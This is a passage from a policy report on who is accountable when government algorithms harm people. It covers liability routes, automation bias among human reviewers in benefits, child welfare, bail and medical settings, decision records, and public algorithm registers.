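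Commercial suppliers lack this immunity, but a claimant must show that a particular company owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm. The Law Commission describes a medical system for which one firm collects the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth writes the surrounding software. The hospital probably owes the patient a duty, but may have used the system as intended. The firm that collected the data may have caused the error, but it has never dealt with the patient, and whether it owes her a duty is unclear.

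Product liability law, which can make producers strictly liable for defective products, helps only a little. The Law Commission is reviewing whether Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 should expressly cover software. An EU directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, already does. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a family's loss of benefits because of a wrong score.

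Contracts often determine who finally pays. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to find and prevent faults. A public authority is in a better position to bargain than an individual claimant. Before it signs a contract, it can refuse to take on liability for the supplier's errors and insist on the right to test the model.

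### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

A case in Michigan shows how these rules work when a system harms thousands of people. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that compared claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. If nobody answered within ten days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any human review. It also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, so people could appear to have been paid in weeks when they were out of work. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts used similar averaging.

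The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the program had made on its own and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

Claimants took three kinds of court action. One was a federal lawsuit to change the agency's conduct. It ended in 2017 with a settlement in which the agency agreed to review past cases but paid no damages.

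In *Bauserman*, claimants sought damages from the state itself for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state argued that nobody could sue it for money on this ground. After years of procedural disputes, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in the claimants' favour in July 2022, by four votes to three. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, seven years after the lawsuit began.

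The remaining lawsuit, *Cahoo*, was against individual officials and the companies that had worked on the system. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claim against agency officials on grounds of immunity, because people clearly had a right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property. But in 2023 the same court ruled for the remaining defendants.

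The state therefore paid with taxpayers' money. This was fair to the claimants, because the state could afford to compensate them and had chosen to let the program make findings on its own. But the outcome gave the contractors and officials less reason to be careful next time. To change this, a legislature could let the state recover part of any settlement from a contractor whose work was at fault. Claimants would not have to identify the faulty component.

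The table below compares the main routes. The details vary between countries, and a claimant may be able to use several at once.

| Who faces the claim | For what | Who can bring it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority, in judicial review | Unlawful delegation, fettered discretion, inadequate inquiry or unfair procedure | A person or group with a sufficient interest in the decision | The court can cancel the decision, but seldom awards damages |
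| Public authority, under British or EU data protection law | An automated decision without the required safeguards or legal basis | The person the data describe, or the regulator | Compensation, an order to comply or a fine |
| Producer of a score, under *SCHUFA* | A score on which someone else draws strongly | The person scored, or the regulator | Information, a human review or compensation |
| Provider or deployer under the EU's AI Act, from December 2027 for public benefits | Failure to test, document, monitor or oversee a high-risk system | National regulators, including after a complaint | Fines and orders, but no compensation |
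| American state government | Violation of constitutional rights | The person harmed | Changes in practice, and damages in some states |
| American state official, personally | Violation of a clearly established constitutional right | The person harmed | Damages, unless immunity applies |
| Commercial supplier | Breach of contract, negligence or a defective product | The authority under the contract, or an injured person who can prove the other elements | Damages, within any limits in the contract |
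| Scientific adviser or official, in a criminal court | Carelessness that caused a death, as prosecutors alleged in L'Aquila | Public prosecutors | A criminal sentence, if they prove that the defendant's own conduct caused the death |

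## What officials do with a model's recommendation

Many legal rules on government models depend on a person who reviews the output. They protect people only if that reviewer can notice when the model is wrong and is willing to act on the error. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do this with teachers' contracts, child welfare calls, bail hearings and medical scans, and their results conflict.

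### How review can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or may act on a false alarm even though the file contradicts it. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a model once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Others show selective adherence, following advice that fits a stereotype and questioning advice that doesn't.

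A reviewer with none of these tendencies may still lack the time, information or authority to correct a model's recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

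Fear of blame can make it rational for a reviewer to follow a model she doubts. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that the model is wrong about a case. Let B_O be the blame she expects if she overrides the model and it was right, and B_F the blame she expects if she follows it and it was wrong. If she cares only about blame, she will override the model when (1 − q) × B_O < q × B_F, which means when

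q > B_O / (B_O + B_F).

If a reviewer expects four times as much blame for mistakenly overriding the model as for mistakenly following it, she will follow it until she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. The formula has the same form as the threshold rule for flagging claims, but it is based on the reviewer's interests instead of the public's. An office that demands written reasons only for overrides raises B_O, the blame she expects for a mistaken override. It could restore the balance by also asking for reasons when a reviewer follows a recommendation that would do serious harm if it were wrong.

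### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch risk model selected poor and immigrant families more often, because a low income and a non-Dutch nationality both raised the score. A reviewer who saw only the application and its total score could not tell whether the score was high because of something odd in the family's childcare costs or because of a parent's nationality.

The tax authorities interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not account for all their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred these parents from repaying in instalments.

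Some of the harm came from a separate anti-fraud team, which investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers without needing a risk score. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same agency. Three years later Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the department, told her managers in a memo that the department had acted unlawfully in that case and should compensate the parents. They did not take her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

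The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, later formed another government. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The tax authorities had immunity as part of the state, and the prosecutors saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

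Politicians therefore answered for the affair as a whole, and taxpayers paid the fine and the compensation. None of these consequences was a response to the specific decision to give reviewers a score without reasons.

### Experiments with planted or doubtful advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which of several teachers should lose a contract after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

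The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after the benefits scandal and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody had run the same test on officials before the scandal.

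The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so participants who trusted both too much would have shown no difference. The results therefore do not show that people resist bad advice.

Researchers who plant errors in the advice find that people defer to it much more. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

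Newer systems and better training have not removed the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from the language model GPT-4o to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored about 85 per cent on the test cases, compared with about 73 per cent for those who received deliberate errors in half the cases. Because every doctor received advice, the trial can't show whether the language model helped them overall.

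Reviewers may also notice a bias and not correct it. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave some participants recommendations from a biased system and others recommendations from a system designed to be fair. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers in a welfare office might behave similarly if their managers reward them for recovering money.

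### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how officials treat wrong advice in real cases. The county's call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that somebody will report the child again or that the county will remove the child from home. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the worker must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

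*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 reports from before and after the introduction of a predictive model. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers were good at spotting cases in which the displayed score understated the risk. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which the correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher and to 15 per cent of the other families investigated.

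Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. When the mark was a mistake, they investigated 57 per cent. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, but the mistaken marks probably led workers to investigate other families they would otherwise have left alone.

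The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information, so they did not have to realise that the software was faulty. They had also done the job before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions explain the result, though they could not test each one separately. They also ask whether workers who join after the model's introduction will do as well.

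The workers did take some account of the model. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county had limited staff, but they chose different cases. They investigated 58 per cent of reports with a correct removal score of at least 18 before the model was introduced, and 71 per cent afterwards.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal record to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends a signature or cash. Officials do not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

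*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial that randomly assigned whether the judge saw the model's recommendation. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not. The table is based on their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
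| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool recommended cash | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool recommended a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge demanded cash, all cases | 25% | 26% |

As in Allegheny County, the tool changed which people faced the harsher decision but hardly changed how many did. To find out whether the new choices were better, the researchers had to account for missing data, because when a judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a signature alone.

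Randomisation solves part of this problem. Everyone who would behave well after release on a signature either gets that release or faces a needless demand for cash. In each group, therefore,

needless demands + correct releases = people who would behave well.

The two groups were formed at random, so correct releases and needless demands together should make up about the same share of each. If the judge makes 60 correct releases per 100 people without the tool and 62 with it, the tool must have prevented about two needless demands per 100. The court can count the correct releases, but nobody can identify the people who avoided a needless demand. The method assumes that arrested people do not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, because knowing might change their behaviour.

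Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge followed the tool a little more often but did not become significantly better at telling who would misbehave. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well, especially non-white people.

They also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and it was again harsher than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, so this result can't show how a current model would perform. The same method could test a current model on these cases without letting it decide any of them.

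Whether the judge or the tool did better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge did better if requiring cash bail needlessly was at least 0.35 times as bad as not requiring it from someone who went on to commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk tools and concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In one large Texas county, a new risk assessment policy reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 per cent, but the effect did not last beyond two months. A short test of a tool can therefore be a poor guide to what officials will do once they are used to it.

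### What acceptance rates can show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level it assigns but cannot lower it. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an external audit that found officers followed the system in 95 per cent of cases.

A high acceptance rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure how well officers reviewed the cases. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officers change the result in 50, which gives an acceptance rate of 95 per cent. If they choose the 50 at random, they will correct about five errors and introduce about 45 new ones, whereas if they choose only cases the system got wrong, they will correct 50 errors and introduce none.

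The New York Times reported in 2024 that Spanish judicial authorities had reviewed 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. Low ratings are common, so this does not prove that the ratings were inaccurate overall. But the officers who agreed with these ratings could have raised them, and investigators could examine what the officers knew at the time.

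An acceptance rate also depends on how often a tool gives its most common answer. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* found, from 251,917 court hearings, that a pretrial tool in the city recommended release without bail for 88 per cent of people. A judge who released everyone on those terms without looking at the tool would agree with it 88 per cent of the time.

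### Why the findings conflict

The results differ partly because the reviewers had different information. Allegheny workers had the telephone call and the original records, so they could judge a case without the score. The radiologists also had the scan, but the wrong suggestion affected how they read it. In the Polish offices, advisers found it hard to tell from the display whether the result fitted the person they were helping.

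The tasks also differed. A scan usually has a correct reading that a specialist could find, so researchers can plant an error and see who notices. At a bail hearing, nobody can know for certain whether the person will return to court. A judge who departs from the tool may be using good information or adding a personal bias, and it takes many cases to tell which.

Experiments and field studies have different weaknesses. Participants in an experiment know that no child or defendant will suffer from their decision. The consequences in a field study are real, but other things change at the same time. The Allegheny result comes from one county and from a fault that usually moved the score only slightly, so it does not show that workers elsewhere would catch larger errors.

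Time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to several studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. A contested example is a strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. The number of targets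 does not show how long anyone spent reviewing this one, because many people could have worked at once. To judge the review, outsiders would need to know who approved the target, what that person saw and how much time they had.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts this assumption.

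The first group of policies is easy to evade, because an office can add a person who approves everything. The second group gives people real discretion, but they often use it badly. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions have overridden recommendations to release people, and some have treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The third group asks reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green points out that automation bias persists after training, and that a risk score can lead people to weigh risk more heavily than other considerations without noticing.

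His second charge, about accountability, is that a human reviewer allows an agency to praise an algorithm as better than people and, when it fails, to blame the person who used it. Austria's employment service, for instance, advertised its algorithm's precision but also defended it as only a second opinion.

In Detroit, police arrested an innocent black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his picture. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. The detectives were in Elish's moral crumple zone, though they also had some power to prevent the harm.

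Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first rule out uses that would violate basic rights no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, they would ask how much discretion the decision requires and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
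| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that they do better together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the algorithm. The agency would keep monitoring the officials' decisions after launch. It would also publish its justification and obtain approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

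The requirement for evidence is sound because none of the policies in the survey made agencies test reviewers and the algorithm together before launch, and a signed justification would give a parliament or court something to question senior officials about. But a laboratory test can miss things that matter in the field, such as the telephone calls and county records in Allegheny. So agencies should begin with a limited trial on real cases, as Dane County did, if they can do so without putting people at serious risk.

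Public approval is a weaker safeguard. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher fight against fraud, and they might well have approved the scorecard if they had voted on it in 2013. An elected body can decide whether a use is acceptable, but it needs independent advice on whether the evidence is good.

### Why keep individual review

Green calls for agencies to stop treating the presence of people in these decisions as sufficient protection, though he does not want to remove them. The Allegheny study supports keeping people involved, because a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score. Tests before launch would not have prevented the wrong scores, since the fault arose when the model received live data.

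Officials may also know that a model has become outdated. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three Pennsylvania health departments a map of overdose risk, predicted by a model trained on the prescription records of more than five million patients. The officials saw uses for the map but doubted that it matched the epidemic in their areas. A growing share of deaths came from illegal drugs contaminated with fentanyl, which prescription records are less likely to capture. The researchers did not test whether the officials would have made better decisions than the model, but the officials had identified a gap in its data.

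Reviewers in these examples had information that was not in the model's inputs. The case for individual review is much weaker if a reviewer sees only the model's output or the same few figures that went into it. The office would then do better to spend the money on checking the model and handling appeals.

### What a reviewer needs before blame is fair

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have

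- a practical means to intervene and override the system,
- access to the information needed to evaluate its output,
- the freedom to override it when appropriate, and
- intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to fair decisions.

The last condition depends on the organisation as well as the reviewer's character. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices. Managers' targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

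The EDPS also recommends giving reviewers enough time for each review and training that includes examples of the system's failures. In Spain's Basque Country, judges and police reportedly lacked the training to interpret a risk score for domestic violence and sometimes followed it without question. An office can also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation. At airports, software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to a luggage scan and then tells the operator whether they caught it. A welfare office could do the same with invented files, as long as no real family's claim depended on them.

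The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to treat a system as though it decided on its own when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. This is stricter than British law, under which the safeguards for automated decisions can cease to apply if a reviewer is meaningfully involved. The EDPS's approach would also discourage managers from using a reviewer to avoid testing the model properly.

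A forum that wants to know whether a reviewer deserves blame can ask whether other people had met their obligations to her.

| What the reviewer needs | Who should provide it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons for a flag, and evidence that does not depend on the score | Commissioner, modeller and software engineer | Dutch reviewers could not tell why the model suspected a family |
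| Enough time for each case | Managers who set the workload | Polish advisers had too many jobseekers to review results properly |
| Permission to disagree without being penalised | Senior managers | Some Polish managers prohibited changes to the result |
| Training that includes the system's known errors | Modeller and managers | Basque judges and police were unsure how to use a risk score |
| Targets that reward correct decisions | Senior officials and ministers | Robodebt staff approved notices without checking them |
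| Evidence that people can do the task | Commissioner, before launch | Agencies relied on a safeguard that nobody had tested |

If these conditions were in place and the reviewer approved a file without opening it, she deserves blame. If one was missing, the forum should ask whether meeting it would have made a difference. A reviewer who never saw the reasons for a score can still be held responsible for ignoring a document that plainly contradicted it, but she should not be held responsible for missing an error that only those reasons could have revealed. If she reported that she lacked the time or information to do the job and her managers did nothing, most of the blame shifts to them.

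Ministers have less excuse than reviewers such as benefits officers, who have to work with the screen and caseload they are given. A minister who receives an epidemic projection without its assumptions can send it back, ask for another scenario or summon the modeller. If she doesn't have time for that, she can say publicly how little she knew when she decided.

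## Records, disclosure and explanations

A parliament or a court can find out who made each choice behind a decision only if somebody wrote it down at the time.

Four groups need information about a model: the official who decides, the person affected, the auditors and courts that check decisions, and the public. A single document will rarely suit both an official who may have ten minutes to understand one flag and an auditor who may want a month to study 10,000 scores.

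### Recording the whole process

English judges who review a government decision usually ask how the authority reached it, not whether it was right. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply this approach to automated decisions, including those in which a model only informs an official. They argue that researchers have concentrated on explaining models, although problems often start elsewhere, for example in the purpose managers gave the system.

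Someone can check whether a decision relied on irrelevant factors without following every calculation. She can look at which factors the designers selected, which data they used to train the model, what went into it for this claim and what the official did with the result.

The framework has four stages and 12 steps. The last column of the table applies it to the Dutch scorecard.

| Stage and steps | What to record | A question about the Dutch scorecard |
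|---|---|---|
| Commissioning: procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Aims, reasons, contracts, expected harms and the response to them | Who decided to look for fraud rather than for families who needed help with the form? |
| Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data, choice of indicators, rejected alternatives, test results | Who made nationality an indicator, and did anyone test the model without it? |
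| Decision-making: deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, inputs and outputs, what reviewers saw and did, what followed | How often did a reviewer disagree with a high score? |
| Investigation: audit, disclosure | Findings, repairs, and who received which information | Did anyone examine the changing weights? |

British assumption and decision logs already cover much of the first two stages. The framework also covers daily use, for which Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what people actually did. For example, an office manual may require reviewers to read every file, but the office needs a log of opened files to check whether they do.

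Cobbe and colleagues want records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will ask for them. Recording everything would be a mistake, because a court given a million log entries may never find the important one. Cobbe and colleagues also describe accidental secrecy, in which staff do not record a choice because they do not realise it matters.

Cobbe and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it in an office. They do not specify exactly which records each step needs, and they concede that records are of little use unless somebody has the power to act on them.

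### A decision record

The record below is for a hypothetical claim from the middle group of 3,000 in the earlier example. The claim's score depends on whether the modeller counts repaid files as fraud.

| Item | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2, the version that the assurer checked | M. Jansen, approver |
| Input data | Parents declared €9,600 in childcare costs; the agency sent 11 monthly invoices, totalling €8,800 | P. Smit, software engineer |
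| Output | 0.25 | L. de Boer, modeller |
| Uncertainty | 0.12 if repaid files count as honest mistakes | L. de Boer, modeller |
| Threshold | 0.20, because a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm | A. Visser, commissioner |
| Reason on the reviewer's screen | Declared costs exceed the invoices by €800 | P. Smit, software engineer |
| Decision and reasons | Pay in full; the agency sent the December invoice late, and a copy is now in the file | R. Bakker, deciding official |
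| Times | File opened at 10.02, decision entered at 10.31 | Automatic entry |

The €800 gap gives the reviewer something specific to check, unlike a score of 0.25 alone. If rescoring the claim with the December invoice lowers the score to 0.05, the office can also tell the family why it picked their file. An auditor will notice that the lower estimate, 0.12, is below the threshold. The office therefore flagged this family, and possibly 2,999 others, because of how the modeller counted repaid files. The auditor can ask the commissioner whether she knew about this.

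The record can't prove that the reviewer thought about the case. The file was open for 29 minutes, but he may have spent them on the telephone. But anyone who compares his records will see if he pastes the same reasons into every file.

A minister's record for a school closure would list the scenarios and their assumptions, the economic and educational advice, and the minister's reasons. If the advice combined several models, the record would also need to identify each one.

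Conversations with chatbots are easily left out of the record. An official might paste a file into a chatbot, ask what to do, follow the answer and record only the decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that American agencies that don't create records of such exchanges effectively shield their decisions from oversight. An office should save both the question and the answer whenever they contribute to a decision about someone.

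### What the deciding official needs

An official needs to know why the model flagged a case, how often it is wrong, and which assumptions could reverse its advice if they changed. She can then disagree for a reason she can defend to her managers.

An explanation of the model won't reveal a mistake in the data. If the file contains the wrong income, a faithful explanation will still give that income as the reason for the flag. The official also needs to see the original documents, as the call workers in Allegheny County could.

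Some models are too complicated for anyone to explain in general terms. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, discuss models that estimate how much a policy would change an outcome for different people. For person i, the effect is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0),

the outcome with the policy minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so there is no correct answer in the data against which to test the estimate. One popular method, the causal forest, combines what may be thousands of decision trees.

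Rehill and Biddle used a causal forest to estimate how a hypothetical change in Australia's school leaving age would affect different people. The usual tools for explaining predictive models suited the causal forest poorly, and a version simple enough to follow made unacceptably large errors. Rehill and Biddle leave users to decide whether a more powerful estimate is worth the loss of transparency. Whoever commissions the model should decide this before anyone builds it, because an official who receives the finished estimate can no longer choose a simpler one.

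### What the person affected can find out

A claimant needs to know that a model influenced the decision, which facts about her it used, how they affected the result and where she can complain. With this information she can correct a wrong figure or argue that her case is an exception. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, so many never ask for this information.

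Britain's right to information about automated decisions does not apply where an official was meaningfully involved. Benefit claimants also have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. But the explanation may cover why a family must repay money and not why the office picked its file. The family can also request the personal data the office holds. As another article in Counsel points out, this produces only information about the family's own case, so it can't show whether the tool treats a whole group unfairly.

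The Public Law Project, which keeps its own register of government algorithms, proposes in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) that authorities mention a tool wherever people will encounter it and link to the official record, so that people learn about the tool before the decision.

The EU gives people a stronger right to an explanation of automated decisions, including scores like the one in *SCHUFA*. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated the customer a bad risk. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached this result. The dispute went to the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

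The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the agency can't simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that national law may not dictate the result of that weighing in advance.

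The office in the worked example could meet this standard by telling the family what the December invoice would have changed. With the same method, some parents in the Netherlands would have learned that a Dutch passport would have lowered their score. They could not realistically have changed their nationality in response, but they would have had strong evidence of discrimination. This kind of explanation still leaves out how often the model is wrong and why the threshold is where it is.

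Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the role such a system played in a decision, even if an official made the decision.

### What auditors and courts need

An auditor needs the code, the data, the test results and enough decision records to find patterns that don't appear in any single file. The British welfare department, for example, uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments. Counsel reports that the department's own analyses found statistically significant differences in who was referred, and with what outcome, by age, nationality, reported illness and whether people lived as a couple.

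Auditors can also check whether an authority's disclosures are accurate. In 2024 the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined both cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses and found that one was not AI. The department did not verify its entries, and it had failed to ensure that the data behind the other system were reliable.

A court sees such evidence only if someone sues, and claimants often lack the information they need to begin. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision-making risks to fairness* explains that they must know the authority used a tool and understand how its design affected them. Its example is a Home Office tool that sorts planned marriages to help decide which to investigate. The Public Law Project worked hard to find out how the tool operated, but the Home Office then changed its procedure, and some of the information was out of date.

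Privacy International, another campaign group, spent a year on freedom of information requests before it received some details of a tool that recommends migrants for enforcement action, according to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. Authorities can withhold information if releasing it would harm law enforcement. Leslie (2024) reports in *AI and automation* that they apply this exemption wholesale instead of judging each request separately.

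Judges could see protected material in private, as the EU court envisages for trade secrets. This would help a claimant who already has a case, but not someone who needs the material to find out whether she has one. The Public Law Project is studying what information claimants need and when.

### What the public can see

The public needs a list of the models in use that gives each model's purpose, the person responsible for it, its test results and an address for complaints. Journalists, charities and members of parliament can then ask about a model before it has harmed anyone. Several governments publish such lists, but none of the lists is complete.

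Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect and tools that interact directly with the public, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. It therefore includes models that only advise an official, which the right to information about automated decisions does not cover.

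Departments largely ignored the standard while it was voluntary. The Public Law Project's rival register listed 41 tools when it launched in February 2023, while the official records covered six (Public Law Project, *The Tracking Automated Government register*, 2023). The official total later reached seven, none of them from the Home Office or the welfare department (Public Law Project, *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*).

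The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish algorithmic transparency records. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of which departments had added in the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

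The gap may remain even though the official total now exceeds the 55 tools on the Public Law Project's register. The charity's total has not changed since October 2023, although the government has adopted many tools since then. The register also includes tools used by police forces and local councils, which the mandatory rule does not cover. The public may still know little about a tool that appears on either list. In August 2024 the charity rated 38 of its 55 tools as low in transparency, 16 as medium and one as high, according to Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*.

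Ministries kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records of every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover their associated agencies or tools they had failed to identify. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the newer records revealed algorithms that influence who qualifies for a sickness benefit and what sentences offenders should receive.

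A plan to publish a record can also delay its disclosure. The welfare department refused one freedom of information request because it planned to publish the record later, according to a decision by the ICO, which also handles complaints about such refusals. An authority may refuse a request on this ground only if it had already decided to publish when the request arrived.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Dutch audit office reported that 70 government organisations had declared 433 AI systems to it, including experiments, and that only 5 per cent of these were in the register. Disclosure was also low in Australia, where the information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that 17 per cent disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

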